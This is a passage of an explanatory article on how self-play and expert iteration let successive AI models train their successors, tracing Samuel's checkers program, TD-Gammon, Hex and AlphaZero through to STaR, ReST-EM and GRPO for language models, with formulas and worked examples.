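# Self-play and expert iteration: how a line of AI models can teach its own successors

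## What does it mean for a line of models to teach its successors?

Self-play and expert iteration are ways of training an AI model on material that earlier versions of it produced. In self-play, copies or past versions of the model fill all the roles in a game or task, and the model learns from the results. In expert iteration, a slower but stronger procedure improves on the model's choices, and the model learns to imitate the improved ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, combined the two methods, and AI developers now use related methods to train language models to do mathematics and write code. By 1959, an IBM researcher already had a checkers program that improved by playing against a second version of itself.

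### The basic terms

In a game of checkers, the policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible move a probability, perhaps 60 percent for advancing a piece on the left and 40 percent for everything else. A value estimate is a number for how well a position is likely to turn out, such as a 70 percent chance of winning. The reward is the number that training tries to maximize, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It comes only at the end of the game, so the training method has to work out which of several dozen moves were responsible for the result.

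Search means using computation to examine a position before moving, usually by working through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, here a game played to its end. A verifier is a procedure outside the model that decides whether an output is right. In checkers, the rules serve as the verifier, since under them a player who cannot move has lost, regardless of the model's value estimate.

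The same terms apply to mathematics. Suppose the task is to find how many positive divisors 360 has. A language model writes its solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its policy gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one full solution. A value estimate made halfway through a solution is the estimated chance that it will end in the right answer. The simplest search is to write a hundred solutions and pick the best. The verifier compares the final answer with the correct one, 24, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

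That verifier takes little compute but is rather crude, since it accepts a muddled solution that happens to end in 24. A proof checker, which confirms every step of a formal proof, is much stricter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness. It uses "judge" for an evaluator without one, such as a second language model that grades the first.

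### What one generation can hand to the next

A lineage is a series of models in which each one starts from the previous model's weights or learns from its outputs. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A generation is one model in the lineage, or one full turn of the training loop.

The most direct way to pass on what a model has learned is to copy its weights. Developers then continue training from the copy, so the new model starts with all of the old one's abilities and flaws.

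A model can also leave behind data, such as the games it played or the solutions it wrote. A successor can learn from this data even if it is larger, has a different design and starts from random weights.

Less obviously, a successor can inherit better training targets, which are the outputs that training pushes a model towards. Suppose a model rates a game position as even. A search six moves deep, which uses the same model to rate the positions it reaches, finds that the opponent can force a large advantage and lowers the estimated chance of winning to 10 percent. That figure is a better target than the model's first estimate, even though no stronger player was involved. A successor trained on it can give roughly the same figure without searching. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes this reuse part of its definition of self-improvement, which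 requires earlier outputs and experience to yield stronger training signals for later updates.

### The ratchet, and a test for it

A ratchet has angled teeth that let a bar or cog move one way but not slip back. The psychologist Michael Tomasello applied the word to human culture. In his account, somebody invents a primitive tool, others adopt it, perhaps for many generations without change, and then somebody improves it and the improved version spreads. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, draw four conditions from this description. Behaviour has to change, others have to learn the new behaviour, it has to improve performance, and all this has to happen repeatedly so that improvements follow one another. Where this happens, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, people often inherit more than any one generation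 could have produced.

For models, a ratchet is a process that keeps its gains, so each generation starts where the last one ended. This suggests that a gain counts as accumulated knowledge if the next model has it without repeating the search that found it.

A program usually plays better when it thinks for an hour than when it thinks for a minute, but it loses that improvement without the extra time. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, where a revised answer disappears when the episode ends but the effect of training stays in the weights. Suppose a model needs 500 rollouts to find one correct proof. Training on that proof has taught its successor something if the successor can prove the theorem, and others like it, within a few attempts. If the successor still needs 500 rollouts, it has learned nothing from the proof, even if the proof is saved in a file.

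The test measures whether later models keep what earlier ones learned, not whether it is correct. A line of models can retain an error as firmly as a discovery, so its progress depends on how reliably the selection process identifies real improvements.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who had programmed it.

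The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, using a weighted sum of board features, chiefly the balance of pieces. It then worked backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that each side would always choose its best move. This gave the starting position a new, "backed-up" score that took account of the likely next moves. Samuel tried two ways of keeping the benefit of this search.

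One was to save positions from the program's games on magnetic tape, each with its backed-up score. If the search runs three plies deep, a ply being one move by one side, each saved score rests on three plies of search. When the search in a later game reaches a saved position at its far edge, it uses the stored score, so the new decision rests on six plies. The program saves the six-ply score too, and a later game can build on that. This plainly passes the test, because later games use the result of a search without running it again.

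This knowledge is also narrow, since a saved score helps only when the same position comes up again. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program opened very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game better, and he rated the program a better-than-average novice.

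Samuel's other method adjusted the weights in the scoring formula, using two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha compared the score it had given a position one move earlier with the backed-up score of the current position. If the earlier score now looked too low, the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in the position's favour. It also replaced features that seemed to contribute little, using 16 at a time from a list of 38. Beta used one fixed formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. When Alpha had collected three black marks for losing, the program set the leading coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero, on the assumption that the formula had reached a dead end.

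After 28 games the program was playing like "a better-than-average player", but its learning had been erratic, and Alpha had lost five of the last seven games. Samuel then made several changes. Among them, Beta would now adopt a new formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games, so a single lucky win was no longer enough. In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against a strict comparison of the two series, partly because a programming error had kept Beta from adopting new formulas during some of the later games.

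Samuel's 1959 program already had all three inheritances: weights passed from Alpha to Beta, a tape of saved positions, and targets improved by search. Samuel also saw that if training only required early scores to agree with later ones, a formula could meet that requirement perfectly by counting something that never changes, such as the squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the term for piece advantage by hand, and noted that with the wrong sign on that term, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away.

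According to the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Samuel's Checkers Player*, Samuel's checkers program once beat one of America's best players. That was one game, and Samuel concluded in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro got much further with backgammon. Two players roll dice to race their checkers around the board, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. The dice make deep search impractical because each turn opens several hundred possibilities, so a program has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

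Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that took a board position and output four numbers estimating each side's chances of a normal win and of a double-stakes win. To choose a move, the program scored the position that each legal move would produce and picked the best, so the value estimate also served as the policy. One network played both sides, starting from random weights.

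After every move the program changed the weights w by a rule called temporal difference learning:

w[t+1] − w[t] = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) · Σ (k = 1 to t) λ^(t−k) ∇w Y[k]

Y[t] is the network's estimate at step t, so the first bracket measures how much the estimate changed over one step of the game. The gradient ∇w Y[k] gives the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The constant α sets the size of the correction. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction applies to earlier positions. At 0 only the latest estimate is corrected, and at 1 the correction extends back to the opening without fading. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y[t+1]. This ties the whole chain of estimates to a real outcome and rules out an empty solution like Samuel's count of squares.

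Because the network started with random play, its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed checkers and not leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position was about as strong as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games and that had won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. The versions that later played champions were less self-taught, since Tesauro also gave them the board features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon.

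TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, with more training and a two-ply search, lost seven points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These samples are small for a game with dice, so analysis of individual moves is probably better evidence. Kit Woolsey, then among the top-rated players in the world, studied dozens of the program's games and concluded that it judged positions far better than he did, though he still saw faults in its technical endgame play.

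The estimates behind this judgment were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between a good move and an excellent one. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between on a given roll are so similar that the network misjudges them all by about the same amount, which leaves their ranking intact.

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For some thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a checker to a point where the opponent may well hit it, in the hope of soon building a strong position there. The network rated "splitting" higher, a less risky move with one of the two rearmost checkers. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout, an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out both choices to the end many times with different dice, and splitting had better results. A few top players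 tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

TD-Gammon chose all the moves in the play-outs, so although the rules decided who won each one, the comparison might have come out differently under different play. The tournament results are a more independent check, though not a controlled experiment, since players may have been following a fashion. The preference for splitting meets the test for accumulated knowledge because it was in the network's weights, and the program could act on it without thousands of play-outs.

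Backgammon may have suited this method unusually well. Tesauro thought the dice helped a good deal, because they pushed the network into positions it would not have chosen and ensured that even random games ended. Success in one game leaves open three questions about such lines of models: what they have discovered that people did not already know, where they stop improving, and what they need to keep improving, especially in work where no rules determine who has won.

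## How does one turn of the loop make the next model better?

Chess, Go and many other board games have no dice, so a program can search much further ahead than TD-Gammon did. The search can correct both the program's choice of move and its estimate of who is winning. In 2017, two research groups independently published ways to train a neural network repeatedly on such corrections. A group at University College London worked on the board game Hex, and a group at DeepMind worked on Go.

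### Apprentice and expert

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the method expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move at once, with no lookahead. The expert is a tree search that spends far longer on each position and uses the apprentice's suggestions to decide where to look. One turn has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
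2. The expert searches each saved position and records which moves came out best.
3. A new apprentice trains on these records until it gives roughly the same answers without searching.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one as the guide for the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next turn.

If π̂ᵢ is the apprentice after turn i and π*ᵢ is the expert built on it, then:

π*ᵢ = search guided by π̂ᵢ

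π̂ᵢ₊₁ = network trained to imitate π*ᵢ

The apprentice plays the games because it is orders of magnitude faster than the expert. This also means the corrections cover the positions its own play leads to, including the bad ones. The fourth step separates expert iteration from ordinary imitation learning, where the teacher stays the same and the pupil has little to learn once it has caught up.

The gap between expert and apprentice limits what one turn can gain. Suppose the apprentice's strength is 1,000 on some scale, and the expert, a search guided by that apprentice, plays at 1,300. The next apprentice learns only from the search's choices, so it would reach 1,300 if it imitated them perfectly, but might reach only 1,200 in practice. A search guided by this new apprentice might then play at 1,450, which raises the limit for the following turn. Progress therefore depends on how much strength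 the search adds and how much of that the next apprentice learns, and it stops if either falls to zero.

### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect east and west. Anthony and colleagues used a 9 × 9 board.

Their first expert was plain Monte Carlo tree search, which needs only the rules. It runs many simulated games from the current position and builds a tree of the moves it has tried. Each simulation follows the tree downwards, plays random moves from the tree's edge to the end of the game, and then adds the result to the record of every move it passed through. Inside the tree it picks the move with the highest value of

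r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

Here n(s) is the number of visits to position s, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a there, and r(s,a) is the total reward from those tries. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves with few tries, so the search keeps checking them. After 10,000 simulations the program plays the move with the most visits.

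The researchers trained one apprentice network to imitate the single move that the search chose and another to imitate the share of visits that each move received. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games.) When two moves are almost equally good, their visit shares are similar, so the network is penalized little for confusing them. Training can then trade accuracy on these positions for accuracy on positions where the choice matters more.

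After training to imitate a search on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. This 54 percent win rate is too close to even, over so few games, to show that the network was stronger. But the network chose its moves in one pass each, while the search needed 10,000 simulations for each of its own.

Next the researchers put the network inside the search, by adding a bonus to the formula above:

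100 · π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

A move the network gives a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.5 after 99 visits and keeps shrinking. The network's probabilities therefore steer the search at first, but the simulated results gradually outweigh them. With this bonus, the search beat plain search in 97 percent of games. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, so plain search could run about twice as many simulations in the same time. Doubling its simulations gave plain search a win rate of only 56 percent against the original version. On the Elo scale, 97 percent is a lead of about 600 points and 56 percent a lead of about 40.

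A network no better than the search can still improve it this much because it provides information that plain search lacks. Plain search starts every new position in its tree with no information about which moves are good, and most positions deep in the tree get only a few visits. The network gives each of them a fair guess at the result a 10,000-simulation search would reach there.

In a longer run, Anthony and colleagues also trained the network to estimate who was winning, and used search to produce about 7.4 million further move choices. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in the run, which combined an older network with search. This is direct evidence that gains accumulated across iterations. The researchers reset the network to fresh weights at each iteration, so the gains passed on through the data.

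The final program won 75.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with hand-built Hex knowledge, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59.3 percent when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer version of MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11 × 11 board, was not available for testing, and the researchers did not claim that their program was stronger than that version.

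### How AlphaGo Zero searches

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, but its network had started by learning from human games. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Anthony and colleagues estimated that its training took about 100,000 times as much computation as their own.

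AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position s and outputs a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). When a simulation in the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search passes the value back up the tree, without playing random moves to the end of the game.

For each move a in each position s, the search stores the network's original probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of all the positions that simulations have reached through that move. Each simulation picks the move with the highest value of

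Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √( Σ_b N(s,b) ) / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

The constant c sets how much the search explores, and the sum counts visits to all the moves in the position. At first U dominates, and the search follows the network's probabilities. As visits to a move add up, its U shrinks, and its average value counts for more. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability π(a). The program can sharpen these shares so that it always plays the most visited move. In training games it does this only after the first 30 moves, because varied openings lead to a wider range of positions.

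### One position worked by hand

Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Set c to 1 and run 100 simulations. Suppose the search finds a strong reply to A, so that A's average value is only 0.05, while B averages 0.30 and C averages 0.25. In a real search these averages would drift as the tree grew, but fixed ones make the arithmetic easy to follow. The visits then settle close to this division:

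| Move | Network's probability P | Average value Q | Visits N | Exploration term U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.286 | 0.336 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 70 | 0.042 | 0.342 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.341 |

For example, U for A is 0.6 × √100 / 21, or 0.286. The totals in the last column are nearly equal because the search always visits the move with the highest total, which lowers that total.

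The visit shares, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, are the new training target. Cross-entropy measures how far the network's probabilities are from it:

−(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.18 nats

A nat is a unit of information that uses natural logarithms. If training makes the network match the target exactly, the figure falls to

−(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

The cross-entropy can't go lower because the target divides its weight among three moves. The network computes its probabilities from one raw score per move, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the target probability. The slope is +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C, so training lowers A's score, raises B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged.

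Training has moved the result of 100 simulations into the model's first guess, so the next time this position comes up, the search starts out favouring B. It runs fewer simulations on A and can look further into the lines after B. More simulations would have made the training target favour B more strongly. With the 1,600 per move that AlphaGo Zero used in training and the same average values, B's share would have been about 90 percent.

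### What the game result adds

AlphaGo Zero learns from the search and from the result of the game by minimizing a single loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game from the point of view of the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The middle term is the cross-entropy from the example. The last term discourages large weights θ, which helps keep the network from memorising its training games. Its constant c is unrelated to the one in the search formula.

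REINFORCE, an older method, learns from results alone, making the moves of a won game more likely and those of a lost game less likely. But a game of 200 moves has only one result, and a won game usually contains bad moves. The search gives a separate correction for each of the 200 positions, including those the loser faced. Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE in Hex, running each five times from the same starting network. Expert iteration reached stronger play with fewer network evaluations and improved at every iteration. They also observed that search guards against plans that work only against the current opponent, since it considers several replies to each move.

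The game's result is still necessary because nearly all the values in the search come from the network and, as in TD-Gammon, something has to tie them to a real outcome. One result is very noisy evidence about a mid-game position, but the noise averages out over many games. If players win from a certain kind of position 70 percent of the time, the average of z is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is also the value of v that minimizes the average squared error.

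Because the search chooses the moves in these games, z reflects how a position turns out under the search's stronger play. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximate form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using those estimates to improve it. In a game small enough to store an exact value for every position, no round of policy iteration can make the policy worse. That guarantee no longer holds when a network estimates the values and the search is limited, so the evidence that the loop works has to come from experiments.

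### AlphaGo Zero's results

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It chose the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-play network. But the self-play network was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games was imitating a fixed expert, the people who play Go online, while the self-play network's expert kept improving.

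A second, larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human data and hand-made features, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

At five seconds per move, the 40-day program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. Search therefore added 2,130 points, and the program still relied on it heavily after 40 days. The gap between apprentice and expert was somewhat smaller during training, when the search had only about 0.4 seconds per move. But the lineage had kept a great deal of what its searches found. Even with no lookahead, the network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

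How much a network learns depends on its design as well as its training data. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Replacing an older design with a residual network, in which layers can pass their input straight through, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two as in AlphaGo Lee, added about 600 more.

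### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. Its value estimate is the expected result rather than the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in a draw. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change a game of Go. AlphaZero leaves out this step because chess lacks that symmetry.

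Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in 9 hours and 24 million of shogi in 12 hours, with 800 simulations per move. It could play that many games so quickly because 5,000 TPUs ran them in parallel. Search uses most of the computation in a loop like this, and in the fuller tests of 2018, 16 newer TPUs were enough to train the networks on the games those 5,000 produced.

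*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that each program in those tests had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. If a draw counts as half a win, that is a score of 57 percent, or a modest lead of roughly 50 Elo points. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of its games against the champion program Elmo.

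These matches are hard to judge because the programs ran on different hardware. Stockfish and Elmo had 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four TPUs. But AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a conventional engine tens of millions. AlphaZero could manage with so few because earlier turns of the loop had taught its network which moves to ignore.

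In Go, AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61 percent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The match does not show that AlphaZero was better than the version trained for 40 days.

### Testing a successor before it takes over

AlphaGo Zero tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them. The network that was kept then generated the next 25,000 self-play games. Samuel had added a similar test to his checkers program.

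The 55 percent threshold makes it unlikely that a challenger will pass by luck. A challenger that is only as strong as the current network should win about 200 of the 400 games, and it has about one chance in fifty of winning the 221 it needs. But the test also rejects many real improvements. A network that would win 52 percent of games in the long run has only about one chance in ten of passing. Small gains have to build up until the latest network leads by about 35 Elo points, and until then an older network keeps producing the training games.

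AlphaZero dropped the test. It continually updates a single network and always uses the latest weights for self-play. This avoids the computation needed for test games and puts every small gain to use immediately, but nothing prevents a bad update from affecting the next batch of games.

In practice the risk seems to have been small. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent training run. Anthony and colleagues skipped the test in Hex because it would have taken too much computation, and they found no need for it. Neither group compared runs that differed only in whether they used the test. AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo Zero in several other ways, so its 61 percent score doesn't show how much the test helped. The loop probably tolerates an occasional bad update because search and the game results keep correcting the network. A test between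 generations would matter more if the training targets were unreliable, as long as the winner was decided reliably.

### When search fails to improve the policy

A search can only recommend moves that it has tried. Suppose the best move in a position has a network probability of 0.0001. With c set to 1, its score after 1,600 simulations is still only 0.0001 × √1,600, or 0.004. If other moves score around 0.3, the search never visits it. Its share in the training target is then zero, and training makes the move even less likely. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues mix random noise into the probabilities at the start of each training search:

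P(s,a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The noise η puts most of its weight on a few moves chosen at random. If the neglected move gets 0.2 of that weight, its probability rises to about 0.05, and its score passes 0.3 well before the hundredth simulation. The search then tries the move and can still reject it if it turns out badly. In Hex, the search formula made the expert try every move at least once.

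Very short searches can also do harm. In the worked example, a search of four simulations would have visited A and B twice each and C not at all. Training on those visit shares would have pushed C's probability towards zero without any evidence against it, even though its value was almost as high as B's.

Errors in the value estimates are harder to deal with. Conventional chess engines assume best play by both sides, so a single badly overrated position can determine the whole result. AlphaZero averages the values of all the positions it reaches, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors tend to cancel out in a large tree. That works when the errors are unrelated, but if the network overrates a whole family of positions, every value below the move that leads there is too high, and averaging preserves the mistake. Shared errors did little harm in Tesauro's network because they affected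 all the candidate moves about equally. An error that favours just one move changes the ranking, and the network is then trained on the search's mistake.

Game results can expose such an error only if one side exploits it in the training games. In self-play both sides use the same network and may misjudge the position in the same way, which is probably one reason strong Go programs can have serious blind spots.

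Sometimes the search finds good moves that the network fails to learn. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games, where a network trained on 800,000 moves chosen by tree search still played much worse than the search. A loop built on such a network would pass little of each search's improvement to the next generation.

All these programs also had the exact rules of their game, so they could list the legal moves, compute the position that would follow each one, and determine who had won once a game ended. A program that writes a proof in ordinary English has no short list of legal moves to search, and often no rule that can score the finished proof.

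## How is the loop run with language models?

A program can easily check some written work, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running code against its tests. Developers of language models use such checks in a loop that needs no tree search. The model writes many answers to each question, a verifier picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on them.

### Many attempts and a verifier in place of tree search

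In this form of expert iteration, the apprentice is the model answering once, and the expert is the same model answering many times, with a verifier choosing among the attempts. Suppose the model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts. The chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 percent. If the model trains on the solutions the verifier accepted, its successor may solve the problem on the first try.

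Filtering changes the model's probabilities in a simple way. If the model writes answer y with probability p(y), and its attempts are correct with probability P, the accepted answers follow

q(y) = p(y) / P if y is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

If P is 0.05, every correct solution becomes 20 times as likely. The relative proportions of the correct solutions stay the same, so a clumsy solution that the model often writes remains more common than an elegant one that it rarely writes.

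A tree search can shift its effort towards a promising line halfway through, but independent attempts share no information, so an expert built from them depends on the model already finding a correct answer now and then. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 32 attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to train on.

### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They began with a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a rationale (the reasoning written out before the answer). The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set, and a program discarded the attempts with wrong answers. The researchers trained GPT-J on the rest and used the resulting model to write the next round's rationales. They restarted training from the original weights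 each round to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

An unsolved question contributes nothing to this training set, so once the model solves no new questions in a round, the next generation has nothing new to learn. To get past this point, Zelikman and colleagues used a step they called rationalization. They showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and then trained on that reasoning with the hint removed.

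Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round with hints. Without hints, the model generally had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next, so each generation's gains made slightly harder problems solvable.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with worked examples in its prompt. The loop raised that to 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them. A version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained to answer directly scored 73.0 percent. A random guess is right one time in five, so a correct answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. Some accepted rationales did little more than assert that the chosen answer had the property in the question.

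The loop worked less well on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. After 36 rounds, test accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 percent, and the accepted solutions covered only a quarter of the training problems. Ten more rounds with hints raised accuracy to 10.7 percent, but the hints yielded solutions to only 0.5 percent of the training problems. Hints seem to help little when the model can't work out the steps to the answer. With the older and smaller GPT-2, the loop could not get started even on addition.

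### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a similar loop on Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, drops the hints and takes many samples instead. One round on MATH, a set of competition problems, works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and keeps the matches, up to ten per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
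3. The researchers train the original PaLM 2 on these solutions, and the new model writes the solutions for the next round.

For code, they used 64 samples for each of 2,342 introductory problems from a collection called APPS, with tests as the verifier.

On MATH, ReST-EM raised the largest model's test accuracy by about 6 percentage points, mostly in the first round. Accuracy was 41 percent after the second round and 41.9 percent after the third. On APPS, the second round made the model worse, both on new APPS problems and on a separate coding test. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising for both MATH and APPS, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. ReST-EM reused the same problems every round, unlike AlphaZero, whose games continually supplied new positions.

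To test whether repeated rounds helped, the researchers drew three times as many solutions from the original model and trained on them in a single round. This gave 40.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for three rounds. The difference suggests that better models wrote better training data, but 1.6 points is a small margin. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000. The researchers said this might be due to variation between runs, but they lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to measure it.

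The model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones. This finding was fairly robust, and held even when both training sets covered the same 5,000 or so questions with one solution each. Singh and colleagues guess that a model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would naturally write.

The two groups disagree about where extra solutions should come from. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more randomly produced right answers with wrong reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. Singh and colleagues got good results with similarly random sampling, but found in preliminary experiments that hints produced bad reasoning. PaLM 2's greater ability may explain the difference, since a stronger model is less likely to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, but neither group tested this.

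### Learning from wrong answers too: GRPO

STaR and ReST-EM throw wrong answers away, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains the model on them, making it less likely to repeat them. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well each attempt is going. This value model is usually about as large as the language model itself. GRPO does without it and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If the model makes G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

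Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts correctly answer the earlier question of how many positive divisors 360 has, which is 24. Those two earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right rollout gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the right rollouts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

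| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure within a group has a large effect on the model. If all eight attempts are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the verifier. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Such groups are common on hard problems. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts gets 16 out of 16 wrong about 85 percent of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than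 other methods because each score depends on the rest of its group.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. If an attempt makes two mistakes that cancel out and ends in 24, both mistakes get +1.73. Only averaging across attempts separates good steps from bad ones. Suppose both right attempts and two of the six wrong ones double-check their arithmetic. Double-checking then totals 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or +2.3, and becomes more common. A habit that appears in half of each group, one right attempt and three wrong ones, totals 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero before rounding.

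Two further terms keep the updates under control. For each attempt, GRPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · D

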